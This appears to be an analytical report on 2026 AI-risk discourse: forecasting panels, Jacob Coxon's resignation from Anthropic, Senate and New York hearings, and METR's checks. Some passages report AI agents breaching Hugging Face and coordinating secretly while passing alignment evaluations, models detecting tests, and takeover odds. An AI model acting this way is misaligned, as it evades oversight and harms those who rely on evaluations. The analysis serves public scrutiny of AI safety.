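The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), could eventually make that comparison. It repeatedly collects forecasts from the same people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this may help identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

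LEAP also records what kind of expert each member is. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. So a headline about LEAP's "median expert" describes a group made up mostly of economists and think-tank staff (57%). A panel with more engineers might have a different median even if each person's views stayed the same.

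Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Because this disagreement is about the future, it does not yet count against either side. It also provides little evidence about what ordinary lab staff think, since lab leaders' views may not match those of their employees.

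*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a statistic presented as the probability that LEAP's expert panel gave to rapid AI progress. The question had asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. A member who answered 30% was predicting how the panel would vote, and might personally have been certain that progress would be slow.

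The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides an early check on LEAP's accuracy. In April and May 2026, members predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, according to the evaluator METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

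On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record can only rise, so the public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it. Anyone who answered in the last three days of the survey could have seen METR's result first. The comparison again groups computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers as "experts".

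No published scores from 2025 or 2026 appear to separate industry staff, academics and superforecasters, so nobody can yet say whether lab staff or academics forecast AI more accurately. A few famous predictions are not enough to compare the groups, because people remember striking predictions and forget how many others the same speakers made.

Even after LEAP's questions resolve, the panel may be too small to detect a modest difference between groups. With 57 people from industry and 63 computer scientists, their average accuracy would have to differ by about 0.36 standard deviations to be clearly distinguishable from chance. That is twice the largest gap between groups in the 2022 tournament. Dual affiliations would make the comparison even less clear, since a professor who also works for a developer could belong in either group.

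If industry employees made more accurate forecasts than academics, the result would also be hard to interpret. An employee who predicts the score of their employer's next model may have already seen the test results, and so could be accurate without having better judgement than a professor. Questions about rival companies' models, or about AI's effects on employment and crime, would reduce that advantage and test skill more fairly.

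## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. His account had fewer than a hundred followers, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026), a profile that draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

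The next day, Axios' *Scoop* reported that his first post had more than 115 million views. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo (2026), in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, gave 169 million on the morning of 13 September. The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), but X counts views, which can include several by the same person. Within about two days, politicians in the United States and Britain had responded publicly.

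### What Coxon wrote

The table sorts the main statements in Coxon's thread. Some are about how companies ought to behave and who should make decisions about AI, so they are neither testimony about facts nor technical opinion.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear in private | Fact testimony about what he heard |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact testimony about colleagues, extended to a whole industry |
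| Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic have but feel locked in a race | Fact testimony mixed with his reading of colleagues' attitudes |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power | Expert opinion |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | Expert opinion, on a comparison that goes well beyond AI |
| American labs could now agree to slow down, but preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models | Opinion about politics more than technology |
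| Neither company is acting responsibly, and a private company should not start the "endgame" | Moral and political judgement |

Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The headline on Forlini's article attributed the claim about 2030 to Coxon himself, although he was reporting other people's beliefs. He also told colleagues on the day he resigned that he feared human extinction without global coordination, but the thread gives no probability or date of his own.

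His next post also weakens the general claim, because if many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", then the belief he described is less common there than at Anthropic. But he knew OpenAI much better. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly is, at least as it applies to Anthropic, mostly a prediction about what competition will do, together with a judgement that entering the race was wrong. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

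Coxon also told Axios that models know when they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had not said this in the thread. It is factual testimony directly relevant to safety, and outsiders with access to the models could check it.

### Coxon's academic record

The profile based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting says Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge, finishing in 2020, and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and a bronze in 2017. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* confirms the bronze. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says he built his career inside the labs rather than through academic research. Neither profile mentions a doctorate or a university post.

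Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field. Free Press Journal cites reports that he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of the company's most widely used models. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" and said his job was "building the brain" while other people taught it how to behave.

He had also published research relevant to safety. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which lists Coxon as the third of its six authors, cites *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper by an OpenAI team. The OpenAI team trained language models in which nearly all the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, were zero, then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times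 smaller than in ordinary models, which made them easier to understand. However, such models are very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Coxon had contributory expertise in training large models and some in examining how they work. Neither would qualify him to say whether American and Chinese companies could agree to slow down. He also had less experience of safety research than Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied to the thread that night.

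### Earlier warnings from people with more standing

Several people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings since 2023. The table follows the comparison in Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) and adds a few details from other sources.

| Who and when | Position | Warning | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI pioneer leaving Google, later a Nobel laureate | General AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought | No comparable count |
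| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of an OpenAI team on controlling superhuman AI, with a doctorate in machine learning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views, counting date not given |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of Anthropic's safeguards research team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Open letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | No comparable count |
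| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 150 million views in 48 hours |

Hinton is also known for putting the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The commentator Andrew Doyle writes that Hinton gave those odds after leaving Google, and that they were for human extinction within 30 years.

The view counts for Leike and Sharma may be unreliable. A note at the end of Lichtenberg's article says that *Fortune*'s journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the facts. The blogger paddo gives nearly the same figures, 6 million and 1 million, but may have copied them from Lichtenberg's article, which the post cites elsewhere, so the match does not confirm them. Lichtenberg's article also describes Joe Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher who backed Coxon, but Benton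 had already left the company, as he explained the following day (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

Even large errors in the view counts would leave Coxon far ahead. If Leike's post had three times as many views as Lichtenberg reported, it would have had 18.3 million, and Coxon's 169 million would still be about nine times as many. The comparison with Sharma is fairer because both counts cover roughly the first 48 hours. By those counts, Coxon had about 150 times as many views.

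It is also uncertain how many people signed the July letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, put the number at more than 1,300. Lichtenberg's lower figure appeared a day later, so signatures added between the two articles cannot explain the gap. By either count, the signatories had far more combined lab experience than Coxon, and they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic.

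### Lab employment and the wording of the warning

Leike and Sharma had worked at the same two companies as Coxon, in more senior jobs. Lab employment therefore cannot explain why his warning spread so much further than theirs, though it may still have been necessary for that reach. Everyone in the comparison had worked for an AI company, so it does not show how many people would have read the same seven posts from a professor.

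Journalists cited his past employers to explain why he mattered. *Time* headlined its interview *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), and Hindustan Times headlined its article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). Both headlines present his work building the technology as the reason to listen to him. Leike and Sharma had worked on making AI safe, whereas Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so readers may find his warning more surprising.

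The warnings also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. The line he quotes from Leike is a complaint about one company's priorities, while Coxon reported that AI's own builders believed it could kill everyone within a few years. Reporters in 2023 also led with a specific danger, Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate about biological weapons. Nobody appears to have tested how much of Coxon's reach came from his wording. A simple test would be to show both texts, without the writers' names, to randomly chosen readers and ask which they would rather share.

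### Agreement from serving staff

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

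The blogger paddo thinks the thread spread because these replies turned one person's claim into something closer to an official disclosure. Lichtenberg also lists the replies among the few concrete differences from earlier cases. Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the thread spread, but the attention could also have prompted replies, since senior staff have more reason to comment on a resignation that is already widely discussed.

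The replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people building AI privately fear it, since Hubinger and Marks are two such people. Hubinger's account of his own belief does not depend on Coxon's account. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, vouched for his sincerity and wrote that many former colleagues there were "terrified" of the systems they were building.

The same replies give much less support to the view that AI really might kill everyone. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked on safety at the same company, where they would have seen much of the same evidence and heard the same arguments. The Olympiad record also shows that Benton and Coxon were on the same British team in 2017. By Goldman's reasoning, a listener should not treat four people with so much in common as four independent sources.

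Hubinger's estimate also runs to a later date than the one Coxon reported. "Within the next decade" means by 2036, while the end of the decade usually means about 2030. Someone could think the risk is greater than 10% by 2036 but very small by 2030. Marks came closer to Coxon's date when he wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", but he gave no probability.

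It is also unclear how widely staff hold the belief. People who agreed with Coxon had a reason to reply, while those who disagreed may have preferred not to comment on a colleague's resignation. paddo found that two safety employees at OpenAI supported a slowdown and that Pachocki called for "extreme caution", but this is far from confirming that most staff expect a serious chance of extinction. An anonymous survey of everyone at both companies, run by outsiders, would answer the question much better than replies on X.

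### The forfeited shares

A costly signal is an act that makes a statement more credible because an insincere speaker would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. He left after four months. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so leaving early was probably expensive, although neither Coxon nor Axios gave a figure.

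Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products seem powerful and raise the companies' valuations. Coxon said that, having made this sacrifice, he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

How far the act should move a listener depends on this ratio:

P(resigns before the shares vest, given that he is sincere) ÷ P(resigns before the shares vest, given that he is not)

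Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 in 100 employees who sincerely feared extinction would resign at that point, but only 1 in 1,000 who did not. Sincere employees would then be 30 times as likely to resign, and a listener who began at even odds should become 97% confident that the speaker is sincere. Publicity can weaken this evidence. If possible fame or a book contract would lead 1 in 100 insincere employees to resign, sincere employees would be only 3 times as likely to do so, and the listener should be only 75% confident. Coxon had fewer than a hundred followers, which counts in his favour because he could not have relied on becoming famous.

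Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own public offering, but these shares are weak evidence about his motives. Strict limits on AI development might reduce their value, so his warning could cost him money. But he could gain if investors took the warning as proof that OpenAI's products were powerful.

The equity Coxon lost makes it more likely that he was honest about his fears and about what colleagues told him. It doesn't make his forecast more likely to be correct, because people have given up far more than company shares for mistaken beliefs.

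Coxon's shares cannot account for most of the early attention. His thread does not mention shares, and the first post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published its scoop about them. Axios contrasted Coxon with earlier researchers who had left "presumably after their stock vested", but did not establish what any of those researchers had given up.

### Events that prepared the audience

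OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced incidents of its own about a week later. At the end of August, a METR report showed that the Hugging Face breach was worse than first understood. Coxon resigned less than two weeks later and called the breach a "warning shot" in his thread.

Forlini thinks the breach helped because it gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Leike and Sharma had no such example. The July letter's signatories were responding to the same breach, yet Lichtenberg does not credit the letter with anything like Coxon's effect. The breach may have made people more willing to listen, but something else must explain why they listened to Coxon in particular.

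Lichtenberg gives more weight to public hostility towards data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. In a more recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year.

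This explanation roughly fits the timing, but it connects two different complaints. Someone can object to a higher electricity bill without believing that AI could end humanity, and Lichtenberg cites no poll showing that opponents of data centres were more likely to share the thread. Opposition would also have had to roughly double, from about a third of the public to perhaps 70%, while attention to a resignation grew about 150-fold. Hostility to data centres could have contributed to that growth only if something else greatly multiplied its effect.

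### Cascades of attention

Two kinds of cascade could have done so. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people see many others accept a claim and reasonably give their own judgement less weight, so each person who joins adds to the apparent agreement without adding evidence. Either kind can turn a small early advantage into a very large one, whether the claim is true or false.

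The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to sceptics cited by the blogger paddo. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who had encouraged Coxon to resign, helped spread it. Some critics took this as a sign of a hidden campaign. Paddo replies that an agreed publication time is normal for anyone who leaves with a message, which seems right, and planning the announcement does not make its contents less true.

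Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after the thread and rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Those executives therefore helped generate some of the 169 million views on 13 September.

The breach, the quick replies from current staff and a well-prepared launch are probably the best-supported explanations, because all three came early enough to matter and are specific to Coxon's case. But one success and a handful of earlier warnings are too few cases to show how much each contributed. If cascades mattered as much as Lichtenberg suggests, luck did too, and the same thread might have gone unnoticed a week earlier. The number of views does not show that the public judged Coxon more knowledgeable than Hinton.

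### Whether Coxon disclosed anything

Several journalists objected that the thread contained no evidence. Forlini quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without giving specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Lorenz expected more anxiety and "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information about their practices" and so was not blowing the whistle on either company. Forlini largely agreed, and wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers who had disregarded warning signs.

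The objection is correct about misconduct. Coxon named no project, decision or manager, and William Saunders had told the Senate far more about OpenAI's security weaknesses two years earlier. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", which Axios used in its headline, and says he only repeated in public what researchers already say in private.

That answer is also the best reply to his critics. Senior staff's beliefs about the danger of their own product matter to regulators and investors, who cannot observe private conversations. If executives tone down their fears for the press, officials who rely on their public statements will underestimate those fears. Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of this within a day.

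It is less clear how much of what Coxon said was new. Benton pointed out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coxon added the claim that insiders were more frightened than they sounded, but he gave no names, quotations or numbers to illustrate it. Forlini saw one possible benefit in this vagueness, because other employees might speak up more readily if nobody expected them to bring proof.

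Forlini's complaint that Coxon offered no remedy is less fair. Coxon raised the possibility of agreements between American labs and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, although he did not explain how to enforce either.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it seemed reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. Access to such models would be a good reason to defer to Coxon if he had based his warning on something he saw in one. But the evidence in his thread was mostly public, including the Hugging Face breach and recent AI progress, so a professor could have assessed it just as well.

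### Amodei's response

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also called for a slowdown in a CBS News interview, published as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*. His agreement supports Coxon's account of what the company's leaders believe. It adds little evidence about the danger itself, because Amodei had been warning about catastrophic risks for years and led the company where Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had formed or discussed their views.

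The chief executive's motives are also hard to judge. Calling his own technology dangerous shortly before selling shares may frighten investors, or it may persuade them that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Unlike Coxon, he kept his job and his stake in the company.

Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what should follow. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo describes the essay, Anthropic would choose its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Coxon had objected to this kind of arrangement, writing that the "endgame" should not begin in "a private company's Slack". Evaluators could help establish whether Anthropic kept to its chosen pace, but they could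 not settle whether Anthropic should be the one to choose it.

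## Whom lawmakers heard in autumn 2026

Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to his colleagues about it. In the letter, which Axios saw, he pointed to Coxon's post and invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September with "some of the leading experts in the world". The three speakers announced were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, and did not include Coxon.

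### Three speakers for the Senate

Hinton draws authority from both his academic credentials and his past work at a lab. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) introduced him as a Nobel laureate who had quit Google to warn about AI. But he left Google in 2023, so his job there gave him no first-hand knowledge of the models that worried senators three years later.

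Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Axios identified him by his institute affiliation. The headline of Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, used his university post. Both labels are accurate, but a listener applying Goldman's test of interests would want to know about the advocacy as well as the professorship.

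Cotra came closest to being a fact witness. She was one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators did not watch the breach happen and could report only what they found in the records they were able to examine.

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing. Each of the Senate's first three AI oversight hearings in 2023 had included a company executive. Leaving executives out removed the people with the most to lose from regulation. But Hinton and Tegmark had long argued for more caution, and no announced speaker was known for disputing their warnings, so senators had little chance to hear the speakers answer objections.

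The briefing took place, and three days later Cirrone reported that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally getting through to Washington. The briefing was private, so the public cannot compare what each speaker told the senators with what that speaker was in a position to know.

### Who testified in New York

The New York City Council held a public hearing on 5 October, convening as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) records 106 speakers in just over ten hours. The table lists the witnesses with ties to AI companies whom council leader Julie Menin's office had announced.

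| Witness | Position | How the witness came to testify |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntarily, at Menin's request |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, formerly OpenAI | Under subpoena |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | Under subpoena |
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | After a warning about subpoenas |
| Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations at OpenAI | After a warning about subpoenas |
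| Alice Friend | AI policy executive at Google | After a warning about subpoenas |
| Shane Cahill | AI policy director at Meta | Meta had agreed earlier |

The Straits Times reported the details of the invitations in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council also subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which did not attend. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Menin planned to take the matter to court.

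The planned witness list in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) also included four city officials, among them the head of the city's cyber command. Nobody on the list was due to testify as an academic, but academics may have spoken later in the day. Even if all 51 council members spoke, 44 of the 106 speakers were neither members nor among the 11 announced witnesses, although some of them may have been council staff.

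Other people did testify. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer for the privacy group EPIC (2026), urged the council to address harms that New Yorkers already faced. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the Tech Action Working Group of the Democratic Socialists of America complained that Menin was letting companies dominate a debate about their own regulation. The group encouraged residents to testify and told them they did not need to be AI experts to describe how AI affected them. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, a shopper whom a facial-recognition system has wrongly flagged knows something that technical experts may not.

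News coverage gave most of these speakers little attention. The Associated Press report of the hearing, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), quoted only Menin, Coxon, Dwyer and Graham.

### What the former employees had seen

Turner gave the most detailed factual testimony. He had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a Pentagon contract he opposed. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told the council he had sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Turner said they "never finished evaluating it" and that Google signed in the meantime.

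Only an insider could have given this account, but others can check it, because the emails would have dates and Turner named three people who could contradict him. He had also told the story in an essay in July, before Coxon's resignation created a large audience for such accounts.

Turner knows first-hand what he sent, but he may have had to rely on others to learn how far the two executives had got. He also said the contract had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". None of these claims depended on his skill as a researcher, and a reader could confirm the one about the contract only by reading it.

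Coxon said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his last work at Anthropic as an attempt to "automate" himself. This was more specific than his September thread, which journalists had criticised for disclosing nothing. He knew the teams he had worked in from experience, but he would have had to rely on others for most of what he knew about the rest of the industry. The companies could test his claim by publishing figures on how much AI-written code their staff review.

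Kokotajlo's main example came from a public disclosure by OpenAI, which he had left in 2024, two years before the breach it described. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", yet had coordinated in secret for days before OpenAI found out. From this and other evidence, he argued that developers were already poor at noticing when a model's aims differed from what they intended, and would get worse. This was expert opinion that did not depend on his having worked at OpenAI.

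The subpoenas do not show that Kokotajlo or Turner was reluctant to speak. Turner had confirmed beforehand that he would attend, and his account was already public. A subpoena may help a witness who owes a company confidentiality, as Helen Toner did.

### The odds they gave

Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. In September, he had reported his colleagues' fears without giving a probability of his own. His estimate applied to losing control, which he said only "could" end in extinction.

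Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", while Coxon's estimate was "more likely than not". If they meant the same event, they disagreed substantially, although both had worked on advanced AI at leading companies.

An overall probability of AI takeover combines several judgements, and lab experience helps with only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees an 80% chance that a company builds AI capable of taking over, a 70% chance that no government stops it in time, and a 60% chance that the methods for controlling it then fail. Multiplying these gives about 34%. Lab experience helps most with the last figure, somewhat with the first, and little with the second, which depends on governments. If a political scientist persuaded this person to lower the second figure to 35%, the total would fall to about 17% without any change in the technical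 estimates.

Neither forecast came with a date in the reports of the hearing, so these two could not add to either man's track record.

### What the companies could not answer

Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None gave a figure. Dwyer replied, "I don't know", and said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

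Dwyer had a point. If a city would tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 (again an invented figure), a 1% risk would be 100 times too high and a 20% risk 2,000 times too high. Either would be reason enough not to build the model. But the size of the risk matters when lawmakers decide how much money or economic growth to give up to reduce it.

Admitting ignorance can also be more accurate than giving a number with no method behind it, so the former employees' willingness to give odds does not show that they knew more than the company representatives. Current employees had a reason to avoid numbers, since a high figure could have frightened investors.

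The companies also chose who would face the question. Three of the four representatives worked on policy. Only Graham, whose team tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, had a job that clearly involved measuring the risks.

Dwyer also said developers should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. A representative could find out whether OpenAI has written such a case for the model it is training now and whether anyone outside the company has read it, whereas nobody can look up the probability of extinction.

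Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, and why (NYC Public Advocate (2026)). Policy staff were the right people to answer that. Williams also cited his conversation with Claude about how far AI might go to preserve itself. That conversation shows what the chatbot will write on the subject, but tests of how it acts would be better evidence.

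### The companies' own appeals

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They did not wait for lawmakers to invite them, and made their case in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, examined what the companies stood to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both were also trying to attract investors before their share offerings.

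Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a University of California, Berkeley research lab, objected that the focus on existential risk pushed aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI. Her old job may explain why a reporter called her, but her objection rests on public facts, not on her memory of OpenAI.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for safety tests in July 2023, so Anthropic probably did not adopt the position just to sell shares in 2026. It could still have acted out of self-interest, because a company can spend years supporting rules that would burden its rivals more than itself.

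OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause can be credible evidence of a company's concern about safety, because competitors may catch up in the meantime. How much the company gives up depends on how long the pause lasts and whether competitors stop too. OpenAI said it had talked to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing, and each would give up less in a joint pause than by stopping alone.

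OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on the route to regulation, so a senator who wanted to defer to the industry would have had to choose which company to believe. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

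### Anonymous employees and the Democrats

In late November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

Democratic senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen called for immediate action, as did Sanders, an independent. Kelly said "people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm" and asked for safeguards and independent examiners within the companies. Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development.

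Private interviews with two dozen people are better evidence of what staff believe than the few public replies to Coxon's thread. Anonymous sources also gain no fame from speaking. But readers cannot tell how senior these people were, which teams they worked on or whether all were employees. As with the replies, the most worried staff may have been the most willing to speak.

Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal". If he meant among AI company staff, two dozen sources are too few to establish that, because the companies have thousands of employees. The sources also disagreed on the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

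Kelly and Sanders cited the same insiders to support different policies. The choice between sending in examiners and stopping the work is, in Collins and colleagues' terms, political.

Amodei disputed a separate Axios story about views within Anthropic on how much control people would eventually give up to superintelligent AI. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He is the best source on his own opinion, but his denial does not show what his employees think.

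### Whether any bill came from a witness

The order of events makes it hard to credit any witness with prompting a bill. Sanders was already proposing a pause in AI development in August, before Coxon resigned. On 23 September, a week after the private briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

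Tegmark had told Fox that he wanted an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. The new department resembles that idea, but many people have proposed an AI regulator, and a week is a short time to draft such a bill. The briefing may have helped Sanders win support for a plan he already had.

Menin had also introduced her ten bills before anyone testified. Under the main one, an independent organisation would have to validate an AI system before any business could sell or use it in New York, and every system would need a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Another would make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours. The recent break-ins by AI agents could have prompted these proposals without any influence from former employees.

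The bill most clearly connected to people like Coxon would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Menin said whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That is an exaggeration, since OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Coxon rejects the whistleblower label. The bill would pay only for reports of violations that led to fines, so it would reward testimony about facts, and Coxon would have earned nothing for his forecast. It would also give witnesses a financial interest in the outcome, so investigators would need documents or other witnesses to corroborate their testimony.

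In late September, Donald Trump signed an agreement that set out voluntary steps for AI companies. Izaguirre writes that it largely lets them police themselves, which is far from what Coxon or Sanders had asked for.

Coxon's influence is easier to trace in decisions about whom to hear. Sanders cited Coxon's post when inviting senators to the briefing, and Menin personally asked Coxon to testify. Comparing the council's bills before and after 5 October could show whether the New York witnesses also affected the law. A new clause requiring people to review AI-written code, for example, would suggest that Coxon's testimony had an effect.

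## METR's checks of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026

In November 2026, Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside AI companies. Anthropic already had some from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and is neither a developer nor part of a university. People who defer to a lab assume that it knows more than outsiders do and that its public statements convey what it knows. METR's reviews help to test both assumptions.

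### What Anthropic let METR see

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment there, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But it needs access from the companies, which they can refuse. Like other safety researchers, it also benefits when people take the risks seriously.

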